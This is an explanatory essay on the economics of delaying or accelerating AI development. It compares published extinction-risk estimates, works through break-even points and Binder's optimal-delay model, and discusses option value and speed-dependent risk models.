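Policymakers need to use the 60 percent chance that the pandemic would happen if an AI catastrophe didn't, because a society that stops AI would still face that risk. The pandemic's 30 percent figure is only the chance that it happens first, compared with 50 percent for an AI catastrophe. Removing the pandemic risk would raise the chance of survival by 30 points, while removing the AI risk would raise it by only 20.

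An opponent of acceleration can easily understate the danger of waiting. A forecaster who thinks AI will probably kill everyone by 2050 may assign pandemics only a small share of this century's risk, and that share is too low for a world that delays AI. Forecasters who expect AI to deliver better vaccines may also have lowered their pandemic figures, so those figures would be too low as well.

The correction is small when the risks are small. In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the risk from AI over the next century at 10 percent and the risk from engineered pandemics at about 3.3 percent. Even if all the AI risk came before any of the pandemic risk, removing it would raise the pandemic figure only to about 3.7 percent.

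### Does the ranking survive a change of source?

Ord's figures are one philosopher's judgement, and they cover existential catastrophe, which is broader than extinction. They also run to about 2120, while the tournament's forecasts stop at 2100. Hadshar warns that the two sets are not directly comparable, but readers can still check whether the dangers rank in the same order in both.

| Cause | Ord: existential catastrophe | Superforecasters: extinction | Experts: extinction |
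|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3.3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| All causes | 16.7% | 1% | 6% |

AI is the largest risk in every column. Ord and the experts put engineered pathogens second, ahead of nuclear war, while the superforecasters put nuclear war second and pathogens well below it. Hadshar writes that Ord and the superforecasters agree on the ratios between AI, nuclear war and natural dangers, but AI is 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war in Ord's column and about five times as dangerous in the superforecasters'.

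Some rows are less reliable than they look. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* explains that participants answered the questions about deadly pathogens only in side surveys, without written reasons, because the institute worried that discussing the subject might give someone dangerous ideas. In the experts' column, each estimate came from specialists in that danger, so part of the difference between 3 percent for AI and 0.55 percent for nuclear war may come from differences between the two groups of people.

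The acceleration argument requires comparing the risk from AI with the risk from everything AI might prevent. Subtracting AI from the total leaves 6.7 percent for Ord, less than his 10 percent for AI. For the experts it leaves 3 percent, the same as their figure for AI. For the superforecasters it leaves 0.62 percent, more than their 0.38 percent for AI, but adding up their separate figures for nuclear war, pathogens and natural disasters gives only about 0.09 percent, much less than AI. The two results can differ because the superforecasters estimated the total as a separate question, and medians don't have to add up. AI is therefore the largest single risk in all three sets of estimates, but whether it exceeds the other dangers combined depends on the source and, for the superforecasters, on the method of calculation.

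In the institute's 2026 survey, the ranking depends on how fast AI develops. If AI can match or surpass the best humans by 2030, the median expert sees a 10 percent chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 and a 15 percent chance of one from any cause, and attributes about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk to AI. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert sees a 2 percent chance of an AI-related catastrophe and attributes about 30 percent of all catastrophic risk to AI.

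A rough calculation from these medians leaves about 5 percentage points for other causes in both cases. If the experts had expected fast AI progress to remove most other dangers, the remainder should have been much smaller in the fast-progress case. This is weak evidence, because the survey counted mass deaths, and a technology that prevented extinction might not prevent most of those. It still counts against an advocate's assumption that specialists share the hope that AI will remove the larger risk.

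Other recent surveys cover AI alone, so we can't use them to rank it against other risks. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, covers the latest survey by the research group AI Impacts. In December 2024, the median AI researcher gave a 10 percent chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI, up from 5 percent in 2023. The 2023 version of the question, quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), has no deadline and combines extinction with disempowerment. The audience at that event, held at Harvard, gave a median answer of about 50 percent to a similar question, but they had chosen to attend a talk on the subject.

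The format in which people give a probability also affects their estimate. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* cited the institute's survey of the public, in which people gave risks of extinction about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as one in a thousand, instead of percentages. An institute employee replied that the tournament's participants were probably less affected by the format, though nobody had tested this.

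Past accuracy doesn't yet show which group to believe. By 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's short-range questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that experts and superforecasters did about equally well, and that accuracy had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risk. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 percent. It reached that level in July 2025. This is a reason to expect advanced AI sooner than they did, but it doesn't show that advanced AI will be more dangerous than they expected.

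*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side changed its mind much over four months of discussion, even though participants could earn money by persuading others.

The tournament does support taking both risk estimates from the same source. Participants who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for pathogens and nuclear war, so part of any estimate reflects general pessimism. Pairing the superforecasters' 0.38 percent for AI with Ord's 6.7 percent for everything else makes acceleration look clearly worth the risk, mostly because the superforecasters are more optimistic than Ord.

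### Very small estimates

The superforecasters' figure for extinction from AI by 2030, 0.0001 percent, is one in a million. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why people should be wary of probabilities this low when they come from a calculation. A report that calculates a risk gives the chance of disaster if its argument is sound. Readers want to know the chance of disaster, whether the argument is sound or not. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

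P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a million, but there is a 0.1 percent chance that its argument is flawed, in which case the risk is 1 percent. The possibility that the argument is sound contributes just under one in a million to the total risk, and the possibility that it is flawed contributes ten in a million. The total is about 11 in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. If the report's estimate had been one in a billion, the total would still be about ten in a million.

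Physicists have produced far smaller figures. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one physicist put the chance that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a disastrous black hole below 10⁻⁴⁰. No argument is reliable enough to justify that number as an overall probability. The same is true of any similarly tiny result from the wartime calculations of whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere.

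A 0.1 percent chance of a serious flaw is, if anything, too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers would be retracted if all were scrutinized as closely as those in top journals. They also report that hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1 to 2 percent of the time, even though patients' lives depend on the calculations. To estimate P(A), they suggest multiplying the probabilities that the underlying theory is adequate, that the model built from it is adequate, and that the calculations are correct.

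Hansson's safety valve also shows how a model can go wrong. The valve has a 1 in 500 chance of failing in a year. Suppose an accident happens only if two such valves fail. Multiplying their chances gives 1 in 250,000, which is correct only if the valves fail independently. They may not, because the same careless mechanic may have serviced both. If one failure in twenty comes from bad maintenance that disables the pair, the chance of an accident is about 1 in 10,000, or 25 times as high.

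Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, a flawed argument can overstate a risk as easily as understate it. But when an estimate is close to zero, the true risk can be much higher and only slightly lower. Correcting for possible flaws in the argument hardly changes a moderate estimate, perhaps from 10 to 10.001 percent. The correction therefore matters most to people who call one of the two risks negligible, whether they are advocates of acceleration discussing AI or opponents discussing everything else. It applies less directly to the superforecasters, whose figures are judgements that may already allow for error.

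A second argument for the same conclusion helps if it is independent of the first. If each has a 0.1 percent chance of being flawed, the chance that both are is one in a million, which brings the total risk in the example back to about one in a million. If the two arguments share an assumption, a single error could undermine both, so their chances of being flawed can't simply be multiplied.

### Find where the decision flips

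With estimates this rough, a sensitivity test is often more useful than trying to determine the correct value. Analysts find the break-even point, the value at which the decision would change, then check whether the true value is clearly above or below it, given the evidence.

Suppose that advanced AI would end all other extinction risks at once, and that we must either build it now or never build it. Building it now is better only if the AI risk is smaller than all the other risks combined. The published estimates don't settle whether it is. Ord's figures support never building it, the experts' figures are exactly balanced, and the superforecasters' figures can support either choice.

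A ten-year delay has a different break-even point. With the invented figures, the delay broke even if it cut the transition risk by about a fifth. The next table gives the break-even points for the published estimates, calculated by spreading the other risks evenly over each source's period, taking ten years' worth, and dividing that by the AI risk.

| Source | AI risk | All other risks | Other risks over ten years | Cut in AI risk needed |
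|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 10% | 6.7% | 0.69% | 7% |
| Experts | 3% | 3% | 0.39% | 13% |
| Superforecasters, by subtraction | 0.38% | 0.62% | 0.08% | 21% |
| Superforecasters, by addition | 0.38% | 0.09% | 0.012% | 3% |

The estimates of AI risk differ by a factor of 26, but the last column ranges only from 3 to 21 percent of the AI risk in each row. Someone who believes ten years of work would halve the danger should therefore prefer the delay on all four rows, while someone who believes it would reduce the danger by only 2 percent should prefer to build now on all four. Only a person whose estimate is between 3 and 21 percent has to decide which source to trust.

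The thresholds would be lower if AI removed only some of the other risks, or if the figures in the AI column were conditional on AGI arriving. They would be higher if the other risks were concentrated in the next ten years.

There is much less evidence on how far a delay would reduce the AI risk. The closest is the institute's 2026 survey, in which experts put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 2 percent with slow progress and 10 percent with rapid progress. In their written reasons, participants said that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. But slow progress may push some of the danger past 2100, so we can't count the whole drop as a gain in safety. When an estimate's range includes the break-even point, the useful next step is research or testing that could move the range clearly to one side before the decision is due.

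Hansson warns against the "tuxedo syndrome", in which analysts treat a new technology as if they were playing roulette, with known odds, when they are entering an unexplored jungle. Anyone who reads the last table as a set of measurements makes this mistake. Some people conclude that nobody should use such numbers at all.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that when a choice can't be avoided and doing nothing is one of the options, there is no alternative to using rough, contested probabilities. Refusing to use them also favours whichever path society is already on. The refusal lets companies set the pace if they are free to build a technology, but delays the technology if they need a licence first, as they do for a nuclear reactor.

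## Work out how long to wait

The best length for a delay depends on how both risks change from year to year. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) gives a method for finding it. The method can be used for any technology that is dangerous to introduce but would protect people from other dangers once it worked.

### The chance of success at each date

To succeed, society must avoid two kinds of failure. Some other catastrophe may end humanity before anyone deploys the technology, or the deployment itself may end humanity.

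Let *λ* be the background hazard rate, the yearly chance of extinction from other causes. If it stays constant, the chance of surviving until year *t* is e^(−*λt*), where e is about 2.718. At 0.1 percent a year, humanity has a 99 percent chance of surviving ten years and a 90.5 percent chance of surviving a hundred. The risk of extinction over the century is therefore 9.5 percent, close to the invented figure of 10 percent in the earlier examples.

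Let *r*(*t*) be the transition risk if society deploys in year *t*. The chance of success is the chance of surviving until then, multiplied by the chance that the deployment goes well:

*P*(*t*) = e^(−*λt*) × (1 − *r*(*t*)).

The first factor shrinks by a fraction *λ* of itself each year. The second grows if safety work is making the technology less dangerous. Waiting raises the product for as long as the second factor grows proportionally faster than the first one shrinks. If *r*′(*t*) is the yearly change in the transition risk, which is negative while the risk is falling, waiting pays while

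−*r*′(*t*) / (1 − *r*(*t*)) > *λ*.

The left side is the yearly relative gain in the chance of a safe deployment, so a rise from 50 to 51 percent counts as 2 percent. A quicker test is whether the transition risk falls by more percentage points a year than the background hazard rate. If it does, waiting is always better, because 1 − *r* is never more than one.

To get a date, Binder assumes that the transition risk falls at a constant rate *α*, so that *r*(*t*) = *r*₀e^(−*αt*), where *r*₀ is the risk today. With *α* at 10 percent, roughly a tenth of the remaining risk disappears each year. The yearly fall is then *αr*, and waiting pays while *αr* is greater than *λ*(1 − *r*). Solving for *r* gives the best moment to deploy, which is when

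*r* = *λ* / (*λ* + *α*).

With *λ* at 0.1 percent and *α* at 10 percent, this is 0.1/10.1, or about 1 percent. If a technology carries a 5 percent risk today, its risk falls to that level in about 16 years. By then other causes have had a 1.6 percent chance of ending humanity, so the overall chance of success is about 97.4 percent, compared with 95 percent for deploying at once.

Most of the gain from waiting comes early. The first year adds almost 0.4 percentage points to the chance of success, while the sixteenth adds practically nothing. Missing the best waiting time by several years makes little difference, since the chance of success is 97.2 percent with a ten-year wait and 97.1 percent with a 25-year wait. With a 50-year wait, however, it is 95.1 percent, hardly better than deploying immediately.

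### Faster and slower safety progress

The next table keeps today's transition risk at 5 percent and changes the two rates.

| Background hazard per year | Fall in transition risk per year | Deploy once the risk is down to | Best wait | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20% | 0.5% | 12 years | 98.4% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 1.0% | 16 years | 97.4% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 2.0% | 19 years | 96.2% |
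| 0.1% | 2% | 4.8% | 2 years | 95.0% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9.1% | none | 95.0% |
| 0.01% | 10% | 0.1% | 39 years | 99.5% |
| 0.5% | 10% | 4.8% | 6 months | 95.0% |
| 1% | 10% | 9.1% | none | 95.0% |

Immediate deployment is right in two of these rows, in one because safety work is slow and in the other because the background hazard is high. With a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year, society should deploy immediately if the transition risk falls by less than about 1.9 percent of its value each year. If the transition risk falls by 10 percent a year, society should deploy immediately only when the background hazard is above about 0.53 percent a year, which means a 41 percent chance of extinction over a century.

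When safety progress slows from 20 to 5 percent a year, the best wait gets longer, because the technology takes more time to become reasonably safe. At 2 percent the wait almost disappears, because each extra year adds too little safety to justify the risk of waiting. Pessimism about safety research can therefore be a reason for a longer delay or for none at all, depending on how slow progress is expected to be.

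Waiting until the technology meets a fixed standard of safety can therefore be worse than going ahead at once. Suppose the risk starts at 5 percent, the standard is 1 percent, and the risk falls by only 1 percent of its value each year. Society then reaches the standard after 161 years, and its overall chance of success is 84 percent. If it had accepted the 5 percent risk at the start, its chance would have been 95 percent.

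### Why the totals don't settle the date

Binder's model has no end date, so if the background hazard never falls, the total risk of never deploying is 100 percent. Even so, the best time to deploy the 5 percent technology is 16 years away because, as with the ten-year delay, only the risk during the wait counts against waiting.

Suppose two countries each face a 5 percent transition risk and a background risk of about 10 percent per century. Safety researchers reduce the transition risk by 10 percent a year in the first country and by 1 percent a year in the second. The first country should wait 16 years, and the second should deploy today. Both countries start with the same two risks, so an advocate of acceleration who compares only those totals can't tell which country should wait.

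Today's transition risk affects how long society should wait, but not the risk level at which it should deploy. If the technology starts with a 50 percent risk and the rates are the same as before, society should still deploy when the risk falls to about 1 percent, which now takes 39 years.

Totals do matter when deciding whether to deploy at all. Someone who only wants humanity to survive this century shouldn't accept a 30 percent transition risk to escape a 9.5 percent background risk. But if the transition risk will never fall, deploying is still the better choice in Binder's model, because the background risk continues in every later century.

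Planners also have to apply the rule to the whole future path of the risk, because looking only one year ahead can give the wrong answer. Suppose the risk stays at 5 percent for three years while researchers build their testing equipment, and they then halve it. A planner who looks only one year ahead would deploy now, because waiting that year doesn't reduce the risk. But waiting three years gives a 97.2 percent chance of success, compared with 95 percent for deploying now.

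A blog post about *The AI Dilemma*, the economist Chad Jones's work on AI, had a similar problem. According to a correction from August 2025, the code behind the post's table of optimal pauses had found the best choice among nearby options and missed better ones further away. With the corrected code, a pause is best in some additional cases.

### What the model assumes

Binder calls the model very simplistic. Four of its assumptions do most of the work.

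One assumption is that safety improves steadily with time. Researchers may instead reach a limit. If they can never get the risk below 3 percent, and only the other 2 percentage points shrink by 10 percent a year, the best wait is seven years instead of 16. Waiting those seven years raises the chance of success by only 0.3 percentage points.

In fact nobody knows how fast safety research reduces the danger from AI. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, makes this unknown the centre of an economic model of one AI company. The model covers a period of 18 months, during which the company goes from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at almost every mental task. Gan values a month's pause as

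*v* = *mA* − *w*,

where *m* is the rate at which research during the pause reduces all later danger, *A* is the danger still ahead, and *w* is the danger of standing still for the month. A pause is worthwhile if *v* is positive. Gan identifies this as the same condition as Binder's, since it also weighs the safety gained by waiting against the exposure while waiting.

In Gan's main scenario, a month of research removes 8.3 percent of all later danger, so *v* is strongly positive at first. Gan based that figure on forecasts by the AI Futures Project, a research group that puts the chance of catastrophe at 75 percent at full speed and about 40 percent under strict safety rules. Gan chose the research productivity that would make a one-year pause produce the same improvement. The figure is therefore not evidence for waiting, and a reader who doubts the forecasts has no reason to believe it.

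The equation is more useful for showing when a pause stops being worthwhile. With the usual amount of safety research, this happens after about 16 of the 18 months, so a pause that would have been valuable in the first month can do harm in the seventeenth. By then, the company's existing AI has become dangerous to keep running, and little future danger remains for new knowledge to reduce.

In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan looks at moving computing power from paying customers to safety research without slowing the company's AI development. In the main scenario, this lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, and customers lose 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received during the 18 months. The numbers depend on the same forecasts, but they show why anyone proposing a delay should say what it would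 add to the research society could do without one.

The second assumption is that the background hazard is constant. Binder's general rule also works when the hazard changes, but the answer can be quite different. If the hazard will jump from 0.1 to 1 percent a year in ten years, perhaps because engineered pathogens become easy to make, society should deploy just before the jump. If direct measures are about to make the world much safer, it should wait longer. Some of the hazard during a pause may come from versions of the technology already in use, a possibility that Gan's *w* reflects. As in the earlier comparisons, *λ* should include only the danger that deployment would remove.

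Third, the model has a single decision-maker who controls the date. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* observes that most earlier research tried to predict when superintelligence would arrive, as if the date were fixed, and paid less attention to which date would be best. The date is probably somewhere between fixed and freely chosen. Companies and governments each influence it, and their values of *λ* differ. For example, a government that fears destruction in a nuclear war may accept a larger gamble than would be good for humanity.

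Finally, the model gives every success the same value, whether it comes next year or in a century. It leaves out deaths in the meantime, which drive the results in Bostrom's tables of optimal delay, and any preference for earlier benefits. Economists express this preference as a discount rate, the percentage by which a benefit loses value for each year it is postponed.

Discounting the future gives a strong reason to deploy sooner only if the technology would make life better as well as safer. Suppose the discount rate is 2 percent and life after deployment would be so much better that the years before it hardly count. The discount rate then adds to the background hazard, and society should deploy as soon as the transition risk is below about 17 percent, so the 5 percent technology should go ahead today. But if the technology only removes danger and leaves life otherwise unchanged, waiting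 means giving up no pleasures, while a failed deployment would destroy the years closest to the present, which count most. At the same discount rate, the threshold then falls to about 0.8 percent and the best wait grows from 16 to 18 years.

One calculation in *The AI Dilemma* assumes that AI makes life better. While the AI runs, the economy grows by 30 percent a year and humanity faces a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction. A six-month pause reduces that risk to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. The pause is worthwhile only if extra wealth remains valuable to people who are already rich, and either the discount rate is low or the pause reduces the risk to 0.9 percent. In the best case, it raises the value of the future by 3.27 percent. When the conditions aren't met, *The AI Dilemma* finds that the postponed growth outweighs the added safety.

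### Waiting in order to learn

So far we have assumed that the transition risk is known and that waiting helps only by reducing it. Waiting can also help if the risk stays the same but people learn how large it is.

Environmental economists worked out this idea in the 1970s. The usual example is a forest that a government can preserve or clear for farming. Clearing is irreversible, and nobody yet knows how valuable the forest will be. The standard method was to replace the unknown value with its average and compare the two uses. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, showed that this method leads governments to clear too often, because it leaves out the chance to learn more first. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests.

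The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter from a manual on cost-benefit analysis, gives figures for the forest. Preserving it for good is worth 320 if the forest proves valuable and 60 if it doesn't. Preserving it now and clearing it later is worth 140 either way. If the two cases are equally likely, a government that must fix its whole plan today, and has ruled out clearing at once, should preserve the forest for good, which is worth 190 on average. If the government can wait to decide until it knows the forest's value, it will keep a valuable forest and clear a poor one, for an average of 230. The difference of 40 is the option value.

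In general, if *A* and *B* are the uncertain values of two later choices, and E means the average over everything that could happen, the option value is

E[the larger of *A* and *B*] − the larger of E[*A*] and E[*B*].

Fisher stresses in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) that this value can't be negative, because someone who has learned more can always ignore the new information and do what they would have done without it. The result doesn't depend on risk aversion, so it holds even for a government that cares only about average outcomes.

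### A year of testing

Suppose a new technology has a transition risk of either 1 or 15 percent, with equal odds, and never deploying it carries a risk of 10 percent. The average transition risk is 8 percent, so a comparison of these two options favors acceleration, with a 92 percent chance of survival if the technology is deployed now and 90 percent if it never is.

Now suppose a year of testing would reveal which of the two risks is the true one, with a background hazard of 0.1 percent during that year. If the risk is 1 percent, society deploys and has a 99 percent chance of survival. If it is 15 percent, society never deploys and has a 90 percent chance. The average is 94.5 percent, or about 94.4 percent after allowing for the background hazard.

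Testing therefore beats deploying now by 2.4 points, even though the test doesn't make the technology safer. At this hazard rate, society would still gain from the test if the results took 26 years.

Testing helps only if the result could change what society does. If the two possible risks were 1 and 9 percent, society would deploy whatever the result, because even 9 percent is below the 10 percent risk of never deploying. The year spent testing would then reduce the chance of survival from 95 to 94.9 percent. For the same reason, as OECD points out, delay gains nothing if the ignorance can't be resolved. An advocate of testing can avoid the delay fallacy by saying which finding would reverse the decision.

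Economists measure the benefit in two slightly different ways. The first is the value of the information to a society that has already decided to wait, which is 2.5 points, since the chance of survival would be 91.9 percent without it. The second is the net gain from choosing to wait, which is 2.4 points because waiting itself adds some risk. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) identifies the first as the option value used by environmental economists and the second as the one used by Dixit and Pindyck, who studied when firms should invest. The difference is small here, but it would be large if the test year were dangerous.

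A society can also learn how quickly safety research works. Suppose that, for the technology with a 5 percent transition risk, research is equally likely to reduce the risk by 20 percent a year or to achieve nothing. Deploying now gives a 95 percent chance of success. Fixing a date in advance gives at most 96.2 percent, with a wait of about eight years. If one year's work shows whether research reduces the risk, society can continue for about another decade if it does and deploy if it doesn't, which gives an overall chance of 96.6 percent. This is an argument for delays with a review date, when people check whether the research has produced anything.

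Option value isn't always large. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, who found that option value justified preserving more forest but mattered considerably less than ordinary disagreements over what forests are worth. Option value is large in the testing example because the two possible risks lie on opposite sides of 10 percent and one of them is far from it.

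### Three replies to the case for testing

An advocate of acceleration can reply that delay is also partly irreversible. A government that preserves a forest for a year still has the forest and loses only that year's harvest, but a society that postpones a protective technology may lose people it would have saved, and runs a small risk of losing everything. The OECD makes a similar point about climate policy, where governments can't recover what they spend on controls but also can't reverse the warming that happens while they wait for better science.

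In *Environmental policy choice with an uncertain chance of irreversibility* (1985), Viscusi found that people should begin with less of a policy if they may be unable to scale it back later, and with more if they may be unable to expand it. When both are possible, irreversibility can favour starting with either less or more.

The 0.1 percent hazard covers extinction during the test year, but not a pause that never ends. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the pause becomes permanent whatever the test shows, because a ban creates its own supporters or the skilled people leave. Testing then gives 94.0 percent instead of 94.4. In this example, deploying now is better only if the chance of a permanent pause is above about 53 percent.

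Tests are also imperfect. If the test gives the right answer 80 percent of the time, a technology that passes still has an average risk of 3.8 percent, and one that fails has an average risk of 12.2 percent. Society should still deploy only if the technology passes, but its chance of survival is now 93.0 percent, so more than half of the benefit of waiting is lost. If the test is right only 60 percent of the time, even a technology that fails has an average risk of 9.4 percent, which is less than the risk of never deploying. Society would then deploy whatever the result, and the year of waiting would be wasted. In this example, a test has to be right about two times in three to be worth waiting for.

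Some dangers may not show up in any test beforehand. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by waiting, as time passes, from learning by doing, as people use the technology more widely. Waiting postpones the benefits, but wider use may spread a dangerous technology too far to withdraw it. Gan cites one model in which society learns about the risks over time, which favours gradual adoption, and another in which it learns from adoption itself, which generally favours going faster. An advocate of acceleration can use the second model, provided that people survive the early mistakes.

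When both kinds of learning matter, Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit. The regulator caps how far a company may expand the technology in each period and adjusts the cap as evidence comes in. Going slowly keeps open the option of stopping later and gives people time to develop safeguards. In their model, the speed limit gives society the best worst-case result even though the company may care too little about harm to others and may know things the regulator doesn't.

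The remaining reply is that the people in charge may ignore a bad result. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper on how firms adopt AI, notes that a sequence of decisions counts as a real option only under certain conditions, including a credible right to choose later and a meaningful later decision. A laboratory that will deploy whatever happens has no such option, and its test year only delays deployment.

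Testing can be worthwhile even if a bad result might not stop the deployment. If there is an even chance that it does, testing gives 93.2 percent, still better than deploying now. Because waiting a year adds so little risk, testing is worthwhile as long as a bad result has at least a 4 percent chance of stopping the deployment. With a background hazard of 1 percent, that chance would have to be at least 37 percent.

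A regulator may announce a strict rule and then find reasons to drop it once the technology has advanced. Koh and Sanguanmoo looked for rules that a regulator would never have grounds to replace partway, and found that the adaptive speed limit is the only one that also gives the best worst-case guarantee. Their proof assumes that the regulator wants what is best for society, though, and one who has promised voters a quick success may still let the technology proceed after a failed test.

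## Check whether speed shortens the dangerous period

In Binder's timing rule, waiting helps because safety work makes the technology less dangerous each year. Many advocates of acceleration think waiting is also dangerous. The world already has nuclear weapons and laboratories that can alter dangerous viruses. If future technology will bring those dangers under control, slow progress leaves people exposed to them for longer.

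In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), the economist Trammell and the former OpenAI employee Aschenbrenner turn this idea into a mathematical model. They ask how the chance of an existential catastrophe changes if all technology, not just AI, advances faster.

### When the danger depends on the stage of technology

If a driver goes twice as fast along a road beneath a cliff where rocks often fall, the chance of being hit roughly halves, because the car spends half as long under the cliff. Technology works the same way in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's first model. Each level of technology has its own hazard rate, and society passes through each level once.

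To find the total risk, divide the path into small steps. The time society spends on a step is the length of the step divided by the speed of progress. The risk from the step is the hazard rate multiplied by that time. Adding up all the steps gives the cumulative risk:

*X* = ∫ [hazard(*A*) / speed(*A*)] d*A*,

where *A* is the level of technology. The chance of survival is e^(−*X*).

Suppose society needs 50 years to get through a dangerous stage with a hazard rate of 0.2 percent a year. The cumulative risk is 0.1, so the chance of survival is about 90.5 percent. At twice the speed, the stage lasts 25 years and the chance of survival is about 95.1 percent. In this model, going through a stage faster can't increase the total risk, because speed appears only in the denominator of the formula for that risk.

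Acceleration may still look dangerous to people living through it. Suppose the hazard rate is 0.1 percent a year for twenty years, then 0.5 percent for ten years, and almost zero after that. At double speed, society finishes both stages in 15 years, with a total risk of 3.4 percent. At normal speed, the risk over those 15 years is only 1.5 percent, but the ten worst years are still to come, and the total after thirty years is 6.8 percent. In slides for a talk in January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) call this a possible "illusion of risky growth".

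The result holds only if society keeps moving once it reaches the dangerous stage. If it rushes through the first stage in ten years and then takes twenty years over the second, it finishes on the original date with a total risk of 10.4 percent instead of 6.8 percent. Anyone who advocates faster research today should therefore explain what will keep progress going during the second stage.

The benefit of a sudden leap in progress is also fairly small. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulations, the hazard rate today is about 0.1 percent a year and humanity has about a 65 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe for good. A leap ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. The leap would do more harm than good if rushing added more than about a 1.1 percent risk of catastrophe.

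### When the danger comes from moving

A driver who speeds up to avoid falling rocks is more likely to skid off the road. Similarly, if the risk comes from developing new technologies rather than from having them, the hazard rate rises with the speed of progress.

Suppose the hazard rate is proportional to speed raised to a power *ζ* (zeta). The time each step takes is inversely proportional to speed, so the risk from a step is proportional to speed^*ζ* / speed, or speed^(*ζ*−1). The table shows how doubling the speed changes the cumulative risk.

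| *ζ* | Cumulative risk at double speed |
|---|---|
| 0 | Half |
| 0.5 | 71% of the original |
| 1 | Unchanged |
| 2 | Double |
| 3 | Four times |

At *ζ* = 1, each experiment carries a fixed risk however many others are going on, as in Jones's models of dangerous technology. Similarly, in Russian roulette, pulling the trigger three times in a minute is no more dangerous than pulling it three times in a week, but stopping after the first pull is safer. When all the risk comes from transitions, a society can avoid the remaining experiments by stopping for good, but not by slowing down, because it would still have to run them.

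*ζ* is above 1 if running experiments at the same time makes them more dangerous than running them one after another, and below 1 if it makes them safer. The danger could rise because researchers start the second experiment before they have learned from the first, or because a few inspectors have to watch both.

Gan's model of an AI company combines the two kinds of danger. When *ζ* = 1, running an existing AI system carries state risk every month, while building a stronger one carries a transition risk that depends on how much stronger it is, not on how fast the company builds it. Slowing down therefore leaves the transition risk unchanged and adds months of state risk, unless safety researchers use those months to make later systems safer.

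### The safest speed

Most real cases probably involve both rocks and skidding. Let *S* be the state risk society would run in the dangerous stage at today's speed, and *T* the transition risk. If society goes *k* times as fast, its cumulative risk is

*X*(*k*) = *S*/*k* + *T* × *k*^(*ζ*−1).

In the next table, *S* is 10 percent (the same as fifty years at 0.2 percent a year), *T* is 2.5 percent, and *ζ* is 2.

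| Speed compared with today | State risk | Transition risk | Total | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 20% | 1.25% | 21.25% | 80.9% |
| Same | 10% | 2.5% | 12.5% | 88.2% |
| Double | 5% | 5% | 10% | 90.5% |
| Four times | 2.5% | 10% | 12.5% | 88.2% |
| Eight times | 1.25% | 20% | 21.25% | 80.9% |

Doubling the speed is best here, and going four times as fast is no safer than carrying on at today's speed. For *ζ* above 1, the safest speed is

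*k* = [*S* / ((*ζ* − 1)*T*)]^(1/*ζ*).

The speed that minimizes total risk is above zero if there is any state risk, because a society that nearly stops stays in danger almost indefinitely. It is also finite, because at very high speeds the transition risk outweighs everything else. A society should speed up from its present rate only if *S* is larger than (*ζ* − 1)*T*.

In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". Below that rate, they add, faster growth increases both consumption and safety.

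The paper's result rules out stopping forever, at least for anyone concerned only with survival in the very long run, but leaves open whether the world is now moving too slowly or too fast. The safest speed is above zero but may still be slower than today's. If *T* in the example were 40 percent, the safest speed would be half the present one. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, writes that risk "is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun." It overstates this result when it treats the paper as proof that slowing down usually makes catastrophe more likely.

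The answer to that question varies widely across the estimates in the earlier tables. Suppose all AI risk is transition risk, all other risk is state risk that ends with the dangerous stage, and *ζ* is 2. The safest speed is then about a fifth slower than today's on Ord's figures and exactly today's on the experts' figures. On the superforecasters' figures, it is either 28 percent faster than today's or about half today's speed, depending on how one calculates the other risks.

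The choice of *ζ* matters even more. Reducing it from 2 to 1.2 raises the safest speed, on Ord's figures, from about 0.8 to 2.7 times the present speed. Nobody has measured *ζ*, so an advocate who applies this argument to AI needs evidence about whether development becomes more dangerous when companies hurry.

### Whether wealth buys safety

Speed can also affect risk by making people richer. A small loss of income hurts poor people a great deal, so they may accept a dangerous technology for what it produces. Richer people lose less by giving up some consumption, and they have a more comfortable future to protect. Economists have used this reasoning to explain why pollution might first rise and then fall as a country develops, a pattern they call a Kuznets curve. Trammell and Aschenbrenner apply the same reasoning to existential risk.

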